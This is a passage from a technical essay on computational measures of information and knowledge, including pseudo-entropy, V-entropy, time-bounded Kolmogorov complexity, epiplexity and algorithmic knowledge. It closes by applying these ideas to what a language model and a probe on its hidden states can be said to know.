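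Work on algorithmic fairness later led to a new proof and a clearer picture of Z. A predictor is *multicalibrated* if, for example, 70% of the people to whom it gives a 70% chance have the outcome, and the same is true within every subgroup that an allowed test can pick out. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, observe that the outcome among those people is then indistinguishable from the toss of a 70% coin that ignores everything else about the person. The predictor thus splits the inputs into groups, and Z is a coin with a fixed bias in each group. This form of the theorem does not assume that Y is hard to predict. However, the size of the predictor grows doubly exponentially with the length of Y, so Y can have only about log log n bits.

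Hu and Vadhan (2025), in *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy*, recover the log n limit by replacing multicalibration with a weaker condition. They construct an efficient predictor whose output probabilities define Z, such that no test distinguishes Z from Y even when given those probabilities. The same Z works for Shannon entropy, min-entropy and several other measures. They also prove that the higher complexity is unavoidable for full multicalibration.

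For every polynomial limit on the size of the tests, the theorem provides an efficient predictor that fools all tests within that limit, but the predictor may have to be larger than the tests. The theorem doesn't provide one efficient predictor that fools all polynomial-size tests at once.

### The bridge to V-entropy

V-entropy, the lowest average log loss within a predictive family, now turns out to be a pseudo-entropy when the family is large enough. The derivation is short. For any predictor q,

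average log loss of q = H(Y|X) + KL divergence of q from the truth

Let V be all polynomial-size predictors and let Y be short. H(Y|X) doesn't depend on q, so the V-entropy is H(Y|X) plus the smallest KL divergence that any predictor in V achieves. By the Vadhan–Zheng theorem, this smallest divergence equals the gap between the apparent and the true entropy, max H(Z|X) − H(Y|X), where the maximum runs over every Z that efficient tests can't distinguish from Y given X. The two H(Y|X) terms cancel:

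H_V(Y|X) = max H(Z|X)

The lowest loss an efficient reader can reach is thus the highest entropy that efficient tests cannot rule out for Y. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (2026) notes that this maximum is attained when the limits on size and advantage are fixed.

One can also see both halves of the equation directly. First take any Z that is indistinguishable from Y and any efficient predictor q. The log loss of q is something a test can compute, so q must have nearly the same average loss on Y as on Z. On Z, no predictor can get below H(Z|X). Hence the V-entropy is at least H(Z|X). For the reverse, take the predictor that Hu and Vadhan construct. Its loss on Z is exactly H(Z|X), because Z follows its stated probabilities, and again its loss on Y must be nearly the same. So some efficient predictor reaches H(Z|X). (Log loss is unbounded when a predictor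 states probabilities near zero, so one first mixes in a little of the uniform distribution.)

For efficient readers H_V(Y) is the ordinary entropy H(Y), so their V-information is H(Y) − max H(Z|X).

Longer outputs need a different version of pseudo-entropy, and language models are the natural case because they predict one token at a time. *Next-bit pseudo-entropy* adds up the apparent entropy of each bit given the bits before it. In *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) come close to stating how this quantity relates to a model's loss on whole texts. They write the loss as entropy plus KL divergence, and show that an efficient model with a given loss exists if and only if there is an efficient *monotone* compressor, one whose codes keep the alphabetical order of the texts, with the same average code length to within 2 bits. Using a result by Vadhan and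 Zheng, they conclude that next-bit pseudo-entropy is also the shortest length to which an efficient monotone compressor can reduce a text, again to within 2 bits.

Monotonicity is essential if one-way functions exist. Consider a text consisting of a generator's 256-bit output followed by its 128-bit seed. An ordinary compressor stores only the seed and recomputes the output later, which takes 128 bits, the exact entropy. A model that reads from left to right gets the output first and can't predict any of its bits noticeably better than chance, so its loss is about 256 bits before it reaches the seed. If the seed came first, the total loss would be 128 bits. Mazor and colleagues prove that for some sources of this general kind, every efficient model's excess loss grows in proportion to the length of the text, although an ordinary compressor compresses them perfectly.

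### One bit that no efficient reader gets

A *hard-core bit* gives a sharp contrast between Shannon information and V-information. It is a single yes/no fact about a secret that is as hard to predict as the whole secret is to find. Goldreich and Levin constructed one in 1989. Their construction uses a *one-way permutation* f, which is a one-way function that maps the n-bit strings one-to-one onto themselves. Two strings x and r are drawn at random, and the reader sees f(x) and r. The bit Y is the *parity* of x at the positions where r has a 1, meaning that Y is 1 if x has an odd number of 1s there and 0 otherwise. For example, if x is 1011 and r is 0110, r has 1s in the second and third positions, where x has 0 and 1, so Y is 1.

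The reader's data determine Y, because f(x) determines x. The entropy of Y is 1 bit, so the Shannon information is 1 bit.

If an efficient program could always predict Y from f(x) and r, it could be used to invert f. With f(x) fixed, setting r to 1000 makes Y the first bit of x, setting r to 0100 makes it the second bit, and so on, so n predictions would reveal all of x. Goldreich and Levin proved that a program that is right only slightly more often than chance is enough to produce a short list containing x, and applying f to each entry identifies it. So if f is one-way, no efficient program can predict Y noticeably better than a coin toss.

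By Yao's equivalence, Y is then indistinguishable from a fresh coin toss Z. Z has 1 bit of entropy given the reader's data, so by the bridge the V-entropy of Y is 1 bit, and the V-information is 0 up to a negligible amount. If the reader also gets x, she can quickly compute the parity, so the conditional V-information of x is 1 bit, while its conditional Shannon information is zero.

A family slightly richer than logistic regression recovered the XOR of two bits. But if one-way permutations exist, no polynomial-size family can recover a hard-core bit.

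### What does not carry over to a probe

A probe usually belongs to a small, fixed family, such as logistic regression on the few thousand numbers of one hidden state. The bridge has an exact counterpart for logistic regression, but its tests are very weak. If the label Y is 0 or 1, the log loss of a logistic rule depends on Y only through the average of Y and the average of Y times each input. So the rule has the same loss on any Z that matches Y in these averages, and that loss is at least H(Z|X). The best rule, where one exists, gives probabilities that match these averages. The V-entropy is therefore the highest H(Z|X) of any Z with the same averages as Y.

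When Y is the XOR of two random bits, an independent coin toss matches Y in all these averages, which is why logistic regression leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. But a test that computes the XOR and compares it with Y distinguishes Y from the coin toss with an advantage of one half, using a handful of gates. The pseudo-entropy of Y given the two bits is zero. A high V-entropy for a linear probe therefore shows that Y matches a coin toss on a few averages, but other small circuits may still distinguish Y from random.

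Larger families of neural networks don't generally have an exact counterpart. The argument requires V to contain a predictor that fools tests able to compute the log losses of V's own members. Hu and Vadhan get such a predictor by letting it be more than 1/ε² times as large as the tests, which is more than 10,000 times when ε is 0.01. Cryptographers can accept this factor because a polynomial multiplied by a polynomial is still a polynomial, but a researcher who has fixed the probe's size can't use a predictor that much larger.

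The asymptotic terms "polynomial" and "negligible" also lose their meaning for a single network, because they describe how quantities change as the input grows, and a trained network has one size. Over a finite set of prompts with distinct hidden states, a large enough lookup table can match every hidden state to the correct answer. A claim that a fact is unreadable therefore needs a size s and an advantage ε, as in the table of definitions.

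Cryptographers also choose their sources so that a well-studied assumption guarantees the hardness. A network's hidden states come from training, and we have no comparable assumption about which facts in them are hard to read. If linear probes fail to read a fact, that is evidence only about linear probes. The network's weights are also fixed, like a particular RSA key, so a small decoder with the right constants built in may exist even if every probe researchers have trained has failed.

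## How much information does a single object give a time-limited program?

Pseudo-entropy describes a source of strings, and V-information averages over many cases, so neither gives a value to one particular string. Entropy doesn't help either, because a string that is already fixed has none. In 1965 the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov proposed measuring a single string by the length of the shortest program that prints it, and in the same paper he suggested a version with a time limit. The measures in use today are:

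- K(x), the *Kolmogorov complexity* of x, is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints x and stops.
- K(x|y) is the same length when the program receives y as input.
- K^t(x) and K^t(x|y) count only programs that finish within t steps, where t usually depends on the length of the strings.
- Kt(x), which Leonid Levin introduced in 1973, is the smallest value of (program length) + log₂(running time). It has no fixed limit, but each doubling of the running time costs one bit.

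A program can always contain x word for word, so K(x) and K^t(x) are at most the length of x plus a constant. Most strings have no program much shorter than themselves. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, so fewer than one in 2^k of the n-bit strings can have such a program. For example, fewer than one in a million 1,000-bit strings has a K below 980.

A million-bit string that a pseudorandom generator made from a 128-bit seed has an apparent entropy of a million bits. Its K^t is only 128 bits plus the length of the generator's code, provided that t is long enough to run the generator, because the shortest program contains the seed and K^t does not count the work of finding it. *One-Way Functions and Polynomial Time Dimension* (2024) proves a similar gap for infinite sequences. If one-way functions exist, time-bounded Kolmogorov complexity does not match polynomial-time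 dimension, which measures how well efficient betting strategies can exploit the regularities of a sequence.

A ciphertext separates the four measures more clearly. Suppose an English text m has a K^t of 20,000 bits, and c is its encryption under a 256-bit key. A program that receives c needs only the key and a decryption routine, so K^t(m|c) is at most 256 bits plus the length of the routine. Nobody knows a much shorter program for any feasible t. Without a time limit, a program doesn't need the key, because it can try all 2²⁵⁶ keys and print the one result that reads as English. K(m|c) is therefore zero apart from the fixed length of the decryption routine and a test for English.

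The two programs have the same complexity under Levin's measure. If one decryption takes 2²⁰ steps, the program with the key has 256 bits for the key plus 20 for the time, and the search has 0 bits for the key plus log₂(2²⁵⁶ × 2²⁰) = 276 for the time.

The ciphertext therefore reduces the K^t of the text from 20,000 bits to a little over 256, although it gives the codebreaker no V-information. K^t counts the 256 bits of the key she is missing, but doesn't account for her being unable to find it. If the message is one of the four orders, the ciphertext doesn't shorten the description, because writing down the order takes 2 bits and writing down the key takes 256.

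### Strings that take long to make

In *Computational Depth*, Antunes, Fortnow and colleagues define the *basic computational depth* of a string x as K^t(x) − K(x), the number of bits that the time limit t adds to the length of its shortest description. A random string has depth near zero because its shortest program contains the string and runs quickly. A string of a million zeros is also shallow because its short program is fast, and so is the pseudorandom string once t is long enough to run the generator. A deep string has short programs, but all of them are slow. In the ciphertext example, the same difference is about 256 bits when both programs are given c.

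Antunes and colleagues wanted a simpler version of *logical depth*, which the physicist Charles Bennett defined in 1988. The logical depth of x is the running time of the fastest of the programs for x that are at most s bits longer than the shortest. The allowance s matters because the shortest program might run for a century when another, two bits longer, takes a second. Bennett gives his reason for the definition in *what increases when a self organizing system organizes itself* (2012). If an object's shortest program is its most plausible explanation, then that program's running time is the number of steps in the object's most plausible history. He also proved a *slow growth law*, under which a fast deterministic process can't turn a shallow string into a deep one, and a fast random process can do so only with small probability. In *Depth as Randomness Deficiency* (2009), Antunes, Matos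 and colleagues derived a quantitative relation between logical depth and the simpler version.

Many deep strings exist, though it is hard to give an explicit example. There are fewer than 2^(n−1) programs of at most n − 2 bits, so running them all for 2^n steps prints fewer than half of all n-bit strings. Consider the first 2^(n/2) of the remaining n-bit strings in alphabetical order. We can specify each one by giving n and its position in this list, which takes n/2 bits plus a multiple of log n. But any program that prints one of them within 2^n steps has at least n − 1 bits. So each of these strings has a depth of about n/2, even with an exponential time limit.

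### When x tells more about y than y tells about x

The natural measure of the information that x contains about y is K(y) − K(y|x). Without a time limit, it is the same in both directions, up to a small multiple of the logarithm of the strings' length. This theorem, *symmetry of information*, goes back to Kolmogorov and Levin. In its usual form, it states that describing y and then x given y is about as short as the best description of the pair:

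K(x, y) ≈ K(y) + K(x|y)

The right side can't be much smaller than the left, because joining the two descriptions gives a description of the pair. To prove that it can't be much larger, let m = K(x, y), and call x′ a partner of y if some program of at most m bits prints the pair (x′, y). Suppose y has about 2^j partners. Given y, a program can run all programs of at most m bits side by side and list the partners as they appear, so x can be identified by its position in the list, which takes about j bits. There are at most about 2^m pairs in total, so at most about 2^(m−j) strings can have that many partners, and y can be identified by its position among them, which takes about m − j bits. The two descriptions add up to m bits, plus a logarithmic number of bits for recording m, j and similar quantities.

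Both lists require running every program of up to m bits, which a time limit rules out. If one-way functions exist, no other proof can work under the time limit either. Take a one-way permutation f, a random n-bit string x and y = f(x). Since f is a permutation, y is random too, so K^t(x) and K^t(y) are both about n. A fixed program computes y from x, so x contains about n bits about y. If symmetry held under the time limit, y would contain nearly n bits about x, and K^t(x|y) would be at most c log₂ n for some constant c. There are only about n^c programs that short, so an attacker could run them all on y for t steps, apply f to each result and keep the one that gives y. That takes polynomial time, so f would not be one-way.

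The harder f is to invert, the larger the asymmetry. If every attack takes at least 2^(n/2) steps, then by the same argument K^t(x|y) is at least about n/2, up to logarithmic terms.

In the 1990s Longpré, Mocas and Watanabe proved that symmetry of information under time limits would rule out one-way functions, and asked whether the converse holds. In *A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information* (2023), Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues proved a version of the converse. They showed that one-way functions exist if and only if some efficient random procedure generates pairs (x, y) for which symmetry fails noticeably often. Their main theorem uses a probabilistic form of K^t, in which the program also receives a random string, but the result also holds for K^t itself under a standard assumption about removing randomness from algorithms. *Optimal Coding for Randomized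 Kolmogorov Complexity and Its Applications* (2024) extended the result to programs that generate their own random bits.

Hirahara and colleagues also describe what follows if every candidate one-way function can be inverted in slightly more than polynomial time. For most strings from an efficient random source, the shortest fast randomized program is then almost as short as the shortest program of any kind. Such sources would almost never produce deep strings, and recovering a text from its ciphertext would rarely take a much longer program with a time limit than without one.

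Nobody has proved that symmetry fails for K^t. Symmetry would hold if P = NP (if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve), so a proof that it fails would also prove that P ≠ NP. Ronneburger proved in 2004, without any unproven assumption, that symmetry fails for Levin's Kt. *Asymmetry and Complexity of Nondeterministic Computations* (Goldberg, Hu and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that may guess, provided that every sequence of guesses leads either to x or to a failure signal. A short program of this kind can recover x from f(x) by guessing x and checking the guess with f, so one-way functions no longer create an asymmetry. The paper proves that symmetry holds on average for randomized versions of the complexity measure based on these programs, but it also gives evidence that symmetry fails for some strings.

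### Measuring K^t is itself hard

No program can compute K for every string. K^t of an n-bit string can be computed by running every program of up to n + c bits for t steps, but this takes more than 2^n runs. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is *mildly hard on average*. Mildly hard on average means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient randomized algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a 1/p(n) share of the n-bit strings, for all large n. The equivalence holds for every polynomial time limit t(n) of at least (1 + ε)n, for any constant ε > 0.

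One can get a one-way function from the hardness of K^t by using a function that takes a number ℓ and a program, runs the first ℓ bits of the program for t steps, and returns ℓ with the output. Anyone who can invert this function can compute K^t(z) by trying to invert (1, z), (2, z) and so on, because K^t(z) is the smallest ℓ that works. An inverter might fail on outputs that the function rarely produces, but no n-bit string z is too rare. Each has a program of at most n + c bits, so the function returns z with the right ℓ with probability at least 2⁻ⁿ divided by a factor proportional to n. An inverter that rarely fails on the function's outputs therefore rarely fails on random strings.

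The other direction uses pseudorandom generators. Their outputs have low K^t and random strings have high K^t, so an algorithm that computes K^t would tell them apart. But an algorithm that may err on a small share of strings could err on exactly the generator's outputs. Liu and Pass therefore built a generator that adds only a multiple of log n bits to its seed and, under a certain condition, loses almost none of the seed's entropy. Its outputs then make up too large a share of all strings for the algorithm to get them all wrong.

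Approximation is equally hard. For all but about one in a million random 1,000-bit strings, guessing "1,000" gives an answer within about 20 bits of the correct value, apart from a small constant. Liu and Pass show that an efficient algorithm that does slightly better than this kind of guess on all large lengths would break every one-way function. The hard part is recognising the rare strings that have a hidden short description, and finding the description is no easier. According to *On one-way functions and the average time complexity of almost-optimal compression* (2024), one-way functions exist if and only if near-optimal compression is hard on average for some efficient random source.

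So if cryptography is possible, there is no efficient general method for measuring K^t. A researcher who finds a short program for a string has an upper bound on its K^t, but if she fails to find one, she has learned little. The theorem concerns random strings of growing length, and it doesn't imply that K^t is hard to measure for any particular string.

### Structure and noise in a dataset

K^t also gives a random string the highest value, although there is nothing to learn from it. *Epiplexity* (short for "epistemic complexity") separates the two. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, describe a dataset X with a two-part code, first a program P that assigns probabilities to possible datasets, then the data in the code that suits those probabilities. The program must run within a time limit T, and one chooses the P that makes the total shortest:

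|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* S_T(X), and the expected length of the second part is the *time-bounded entropy* H_T(X). For a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 90% of the time, the best program only has to specify the bias, so the epiplexity is tiny, while the second part takes about 469,000 bits. For a generator's output, Finzi and colleagues prove that the time-bounded entropy is nearly the full length and the epiplexity is nearly constant. They also prove, assuming one-way functions exist, that the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as log n. This lower bound is weak compared with the growth they observe in natural data.

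Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity using neural networks as the programs. Storing a network's weights digit by digit would overstate the information in them, so they encode the training run that produces the weights. Their simple estimate is the area under the training loss curve above its final level. It relies on symmetry of information, which they acknowledge does not extend to time limits. For a more rigorous estimate, they train a second network on tokens drawn from checkpoints of the first and count the bits needed to send those tokens. The simple estimate is usually several times larger, but both give mostly the same ranking of datasets by structure.

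One experiment used *cellular automata*, rows of 64 cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next value from its own value and its two neighbours'. Neural networks had to predict the row after 48 steps. Under rule 15 the loss fell almost at once, so measured noise and epiplexity were both low. Under rule 30 the loss didn't fall at all, so noise was at its maximum and epiplexity was zero. Under rule 54 the loss fell slowly over a long period, and epiplexity was high. All three rules are equally short, so K is nearly the same for each.

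Finzi and colleagues also trained networks on records of chess games in two orders. In one, the moves came first, and the final position could be found from them by a simple calculation. In the other, the position came first, so the network had to infer moves that could have led to it. The position-first order gave more noise and more epiplexity. After further training, both groups solved chess puzzles about equally well, but the position-first networks were clearly better at judging which side was ahead. Among natural datasets, web text had the most epiplexity and a collection of small images had the least, with over 99% of the images' information counted as noise.

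More computing power can also reduce the epiplexity. On another task with rule 54, networks with little computation learned many patterns that approximate the outcome. Above a certain compute budget, a network that computed the outcome step by step became the better choice, and the measured epiplexity dropped abruptly, probably because the rule is a much shorter program than the patterns.

Finzi and colleagues also criticise V-entropy for ignoring the computation needed to find a predictor. Their own estimates include this computation, since training and prediction together must fit within T. But their formal definition limits only the running time of P, so P can contain an RSA key that the enemy never changes. The key saves 1.75 bits per order, so the savings exceed its 2,000-bit length after about 1,150 orders.

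### What a network's weights contribute

Finzi and colleagues also define epiplexity for a program that receives a fixed string, such as a trained model. We can do the same with K^t to ask what a network's weights contribute to a set of answers. Let w be the weights and y the list of correct answers to a fixed list of questions, and supply the questions free of charge. The contribution of the weights within time t is

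K^t(y) − K^t(y|w)

The programs in the second term are decoders, since they turn w into answers. Unlike Shannon's measure, this measure doesn't assign zero information to a trained network merely because its weights are constants.

The measure is useless for a single yes/no question, because one of the two programs "print yes" and "print no" is correct and neither reads the weights. K^t(y) is therefore only a few bits, and the weights can't contribute more than that. The same problem undermines any argument that a network contains one fact because some decoder gets it right. The decoder may contain the answer, just as a decryption program can contain the RSA key. A decoder needs only 20 extra bits to store the answers to 20 such questions.

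A long random list is different because a short decoder can't contain it. Suppose a researcher invents 10,000 people, tosses a coin for each to decide whether they were born in Porto or Lisbon, and trains a network on the results. There are fewer than 2^ℓ programs shorter than ℓ bits, so the chance that any of them prints the whole list y is below 2^(ℓ−10,000). With ℓ = 9,980 that is less than one in a million, so K^t(y) is almost certainly at least 9,980. This holds for any time limit, and even for programs that receive the network's weights from before training, because the coin tosses are independent of those weights.

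Suppose the trained network answers 90% of the questions correctly, and t is long enough to run it 10,000 times. A decoder can ask the network each question and then correct the 1,000 errors from a list, which takes about 4,700 bits. If the rest of the decoder takes 300 bits, K^t(y|w) is at most 5,000, and the weights contribute nearly 5,000 bits, or half a bit per person. At 60% accuracy, the network's answers save only about 290 bits, which is less than the 300 bits for the rest of the decoder. With 100,000 people and the same accuracy, the answers would save about 2,900 bits.

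The parameters of a trained probe count toward the total in the same way. A linear probe on hidden states of 4,096 numbers, stored at 8 bits per parameter, takes over 32,000 bits, enough to store all 10,000 answers three times. The probe saves no bits unless its parameters have a shorter description or the list of answers is longer. Some probing methods measure this description length. A researcher who uses a second language model as the decoder must also count that model's weights, to avoid attributing the decoder's knowledge to the network.

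The weights contribute little to answers that a short, fast program can compute without them. Let y be the last digits of 10,000 products. A network may get every one right, but so does a multiplication program of a few hundred bits, and the weights can contribute at most K^t(y). This seems right for arithmetic, since nobody needs the network for it. For answers that take a long time to compute, the weights' contribution depends on t. AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting from only the rules, and a short program could repeat its training. Without a time limit, its weights therefore contribute almost nothing to a list of good moves. If t allows only a few seconds, they may contribute a great deal. A network's weights still contribute the birthplaces of the invented people however long t is, because computation alone cannot produce them.

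Real facts aren't chosen by coin tosses, so the counting argument gives no lower limit on K^t(y). Suppose the questions ask whether a given city is its country's capital. A program that stores the largest city in each country and answers "yes" only for those cities will be right most of the time, so the weights get credit only for the remaining answers. A researcher can compare the best decoder she has found with the best program she has found that doesn't use the weights. But someone may later find a shorter program without the weights, which would reduce the credit, or a better decoder, which would increase it. By Liu and Pass's theorem, she can't expect a general method for finding the shortest program.

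The choice of programming language also matters. K is defined relative to a fixed *universal machine*, a computer that can run any program. Changing the machine changes K by at most a constant number of bits, because a program can include a translator. Antunes and colleagues note that the running time grows by at most a logarithmic factor. The constant hardly matters for a long list but can exceed everything else for a short one. One could design a machine on which a one-bit program prints all 10,000 birthplaces, so the researcher has to fix the machine before she tosses the coins.

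Even then, the measure counts every short program that reads the weights, including those that have nothing to do with how the network runs. If someone wrote the list of birthplaces into the last digits of the weights, where they hardly affect any output, the measure would count nearly all of the list's information as available from the weights. If they encrypted the list first, K^t(y|w) would rise by only the 256 bits of the key.

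## What does an agent know if knowledge is what its own algorithm can compute?

V-information and K^t both depend on programs that someone could run on the data, even if the agent that holds the data never runs them. An *agent* is anything that takes in data and can act on it, such as a person or a server. Epistemic logic, the branch of logic that studies knowledge, has a definition of knowledge that depends only on the agent's own program. Logicians developed it because, under their standard definition, every agent knows everything that follows logically from what it knows.

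### Truth in every possible world

The standard definition starts from the agent's *local state*, which records everything the agent has observed. The agent knows a statement if it is true in every *possible world* (every complete way things could be) in which the agent would have the same local state. Suppose a colleague sees only the clerk's note that the order isn't "hold". Three worlds remain, in which the order is "advance", "retreat" or "surrender". The colleague knows that the order isn't "hold", because that is true in all three, but doesn't know that it is "advance".

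The standard definition and Shannon's measure agree on when an agent has the full answer. If every world has a positive probability, an agent in state x knows the value of Y exactly when the entropy of Y given X = x is zero. The agent knows it in every state exactly when H(Y|X) is zero, in which case the Shannon information equals H(Y).

By the standard definition, every agent knows all logical truths, because they hold in every world. If φ and "φ implies ψ" hold in all of the agent's worlds, then so does ψ, so the agent also knows every consequence of what it knows. Logicians call this the problem of *logical omniscience*. For example, an RSA public key typically includes a number N of about 600 digits, which is the product of two secret primes. Arithmetic is the same in every world, so by the standard definition everyone who has seen N knows its factors. But RSA is secure only because finding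 them is impractical.

In *Quantifying Knowledge Complexity*, Goldreich and Petrank (1997) describe Alice sending Bob the prime factors of a large composite number they both have. Bob gains no information by Shannon's measure, because the number already determines its factors. But if factoring is infeasible, he can now compute things he couldn't before, such as square roots modulo that number.

### Implicit and explicit knowledge

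Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, distinguished the beliefs an agent actually holds (*explicit* belief) from everything that follows from them (*implicit* belief), and gave explicit belief a weaker logic. Halpern, Moses and Vardi, in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994), explain how a database could use this logic. If the database stores a formula α and a user asks whether φ holds, a perfect answer requires testing whether α logically implies φ, and no efficient test exists unless P = NP. When both formulas have a certain standard form, a test in Levesque's logic takes only polynomial time. This test never accepts an invalid inference, but it misses some valid ones, and the database answers "?" whenever the test fails. For example, a database that stores "the order is advance or retreat" and "the order is not retreat" would answer "?" when asked whether the order is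 "advance".

Halpern and colleagues still use the standard definition, which they call *implicit knowledge*, because it helps them analyse networks of computers. The designer ascribes the knowledge to the computers, which don't have to work anything out. But an agent that has to act on its knowledge must be able to compute it.

### The algorithm as part of the agent

To define knowledge by computation, Halpern and colleagues had to decide what it means for an agent to "have" an algorithm. It isn't enough that some algorithm gives the right answer. For any yes/no question, either the program that always says "Yes" or the one that always says "No" is correct, and an agent that can run both still doesn't know which one to use. (K^t has the same problem with a single yes/no question.) Their solution was to put the algorithm into the agent's local state. The state is then a pair (A, ℓ), where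 A is the algorithm that the agent uses at that moment and ℓ is the rest of its data. The agent has *algorithmic knowledge* of φ if

A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes"

The algorithm can also answer "No" or "?". "No" means that the agent doesn't know φ, not that φ is false. If the clerk's colleague asks whether the order is "advance", and then whether it is something other than "advance", the right answer to both questions is "No", because the clerk knows neither. "?" means that the algorithm couldn't determine whether the agent knows φ. With either answer, the agent lacks algorithmic knowledge of φ.

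The definition so far allows an algorithm to answer "Yes" to a falsehood, so Halpern and colleagues say that it strictly describes belief. They call an algorithm *sound* if it answers "Yes" only when the agent implicitly knows φ, and "No" only when the agent doesn't. An algorithm that always answers "?" is sound but useless. A *complete* algorithm never answers "?". If an algorithm is both sound and complete, the agent's algorithmic and implicit knowledge are the same.

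Suppose the smaller prime factor of N ends in 7, and we ask the codebreaker whether it does. She implicitly knows that it does, because this is true in every world. If her algorithm can't factor N, it can't find this out, so to be sound it has to answer "?". But if we ask whether N is divisible by p, and p is one of the secret primes, her algorithm can answer "Yes" after one long division. By the definition, she then has algorithmic knowledge that p divides N, though she could not have found p herself. Unpredictability entropy can exceed HILL entropy for the same reason. Under this definition, what an agent knows therefore depends on how much of the answer the question contains.

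The definition also separates what an agent has observed from what it can do with its observations. Two blackjack players who have seen the same cards have the same data, but their algorithms differ if one uses a simple rule to decide whether to draw another card and the other uses an expert's rule. A card counter usually has an advantage in both data and algorithm, since he also remembers the cards from earlier rounds. The boundary between the two isn't always clear, however. Halpern and colleagues note that one can treat a cryptographic key either as data or as part of the decryption algorithm, depending on the application.

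Agents often implicitly know more than their algorithms compute. Suppose computer A keeps sending a message to computer B until B acknowledges it. A third computer then sends A something it could have sent only after B received the message. A now implicitly knows that B has the message, but its program only checks for the acknowledgement, so A keeps sending it.

### What follows when the algorithm is unrestricted

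If A can be any algorithm, algorithmic knowledge has no interesting logical laws of its own. An agent may know "φ and ψ" without knowing φ, because its algorithm can accept one formula and reject the other. Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, prove that for every finite list of formulas, some algorithm gives the agent knowledge of exactly those formulas, since the algorithm can simply check whether a formula is on the list.

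One law connects the two kinds of knowledge. The agent implicitly knows whether it has algorithmic knowledge of φ, because the algorithm's answer depends only on the agent's local state, which is the same in every world the agent can't rule out.

Algorithmic knowledge satisfies more laws if one restricts the algorithm. Pucella's *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* considers agents that derive facts from their observations by fixed rules, and shows how to obtain the laws of their knowledge mechanically from those rules. One example is a standard model of an eavesdropper, who can split a message into its parts and decrypt it if he has the right key, but can't break the cipher. If he intercepts a message encrypted under one key, that key encrypted under a second key, and the second key itself, he can derive the message. Implicit and explicit knowledge are both useful here, since a designer may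 want to prove that the sender implicitly knows that the eavesdropper has no explicit knowledge of the secret.

Halpern and Pucella compare this approach with three others. One lists the formulas the agent knows. In another, the agent knows a formula if it is aware of the formula and the formula is true in every world it considers possible. A third admits *impossible worlds*, which break the laws of logic. All four can describe any state of knowledge, but only if the agent is allowed to consider no world possible at all. Once the agent must consider at least one genuine world possible, as it must when worlds have probabilities, the awareness and impossible-worlds approaches no longer let it know two contradictory statements. An algorithm can still answer "Yes" to both, because its answers don't depend on the worlds.

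### An answer in time to act

The 1994 definition requires an algorithm to finish within one "round" of the system, but the modeller decides how long a round is. Soysal (2023), in *An Algorithmic Impossible-Worlds Model of Belief and Knowledge*, adds a time limit to the definition because she treats knowledge as a capacity to act on information, which is one of several philosophical accounts. On this account, a baseball player who would need three hours to calculate where the ball will land doesn't know where it will land. Someone who can immediately add 19,822 and 2 already knows that the sum is 19,824, even if they have never thought about it.

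In Soysal's model, an agent believes φ if its algorithm answers "Yes" within a threshold ε, and knows φ if φ is also true. Soysal calls truth a minimal condition and says one could add others, such as that the agent would also be right in similar situations. The threshold is usually a few seconds but varies with the context. Someone who knows that a school has 6,299 students may order the right number of textbooks but not know that 6,299 is prime, because she has no quick way to check. "Yes" can stand for any behaviour that would serve the agent's aims if φ were true, which allows for cases like Soysal's chess player, who finds good moves but can't explain them.

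Soysal also wants to keep the idea that knowledge is truth in every world the agent can't rule out, and uses impossible worlds to do this. In an impossible world any set of sentences can be true, however incomplete or contradictory. Belief is truth in all the worlds, possible or impossible, where every sentence that the agent's algorithm quickly accepts is true and no sentence that it quickly rejects is true. The accepted sentences are true in all of these worlds by definition, and no other sentence is, because one of the worlds makes only the accepted sentences true. So the agent believes a sentence exactly when its algorithm quickly answers "Yes" to it.

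We can then require some logical competence without making the agent omniscient. If agents knew every one-step consequence of what they know, they would know every logical consequence of it, because a proof is a chain of single steps. Soysal instead puts conditions on the algorithm. For example, if it accepts φ within i seconds and ψ within j seconds, it must accept "φ and ψ" within i + j + k seconds, for some small k. If ε is 5 seconds and the agent needs 3 seconds for each statement, it can know both without knowing their conjunction.

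### Knowledge that an outsider can extract

Cryptographers define a machine's knowledge by what someone else can get out of it. In a *proof of knowledge*, a machine called the prover tries to convince a verifier that it knows a secret, such as how to relabel the points of one graph (a set of points joined by lines) to turn it into another. *On Defining Proofs of Knowledge* (Bellare and Goldreich, 1992) formalises the idea that the prover knows the secret if an efficient program, the *knowledge extractor*, can produce it by questioning the prover. In one protocol, the prover sends a randomly relabelled copy H of the first graph, the verifier picks one of the two graphs at random, and the prover must show how to turn that graph into H. A prover without the secret can prepare for only one choice and passes half the time, so the *knowledge error* κ is 1/2. The extractor can ask about both graphs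 for the same H, and the two answers together give the secret. Its expected number of steps may be at most |x|^c/(p − κ), where |x| is the length of the input x, c is a constant and p is the probability that the prover convinces the verifier. The same extractor must work for every prover and every input, so nobody can build the secrets into it, as one could with a fixed RSA key. It also doesn't get the prover's private data, because the definition covers only the knowledge the prover demonstrates. *More on Proofs of Knowledge* (Halevi and Micali, 1998) proposes a stricter definition, which also guarantees that the prover's effort in the proof is comparable to its effort in an extraction.

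### A language model as the agent

Halpern and colleagues had databases and network protocols in mind, but their scheme also fits a language model. The last column of the table shows how the scheme changes when a researcher reads the model's hidden state with a probe.

| Part | In the logic | A model answering a question | A researcher probing the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local data ℓ | what the agent has observed | the tokens of the prompt and of the answer so far | a hidden state copied from the model |
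| Algorithm A | the agent's own | the calculation through all layers (the *forward pass*), the output layer and the sampling rule | the probe, which the researcher trained on labelled examples |
| Query φ | a statement | a question in the prompt | the property that the labels describe |
| Answer | "Yes", "No" or "?" | text, such as "Canberra" or "I don't know" | a probability |

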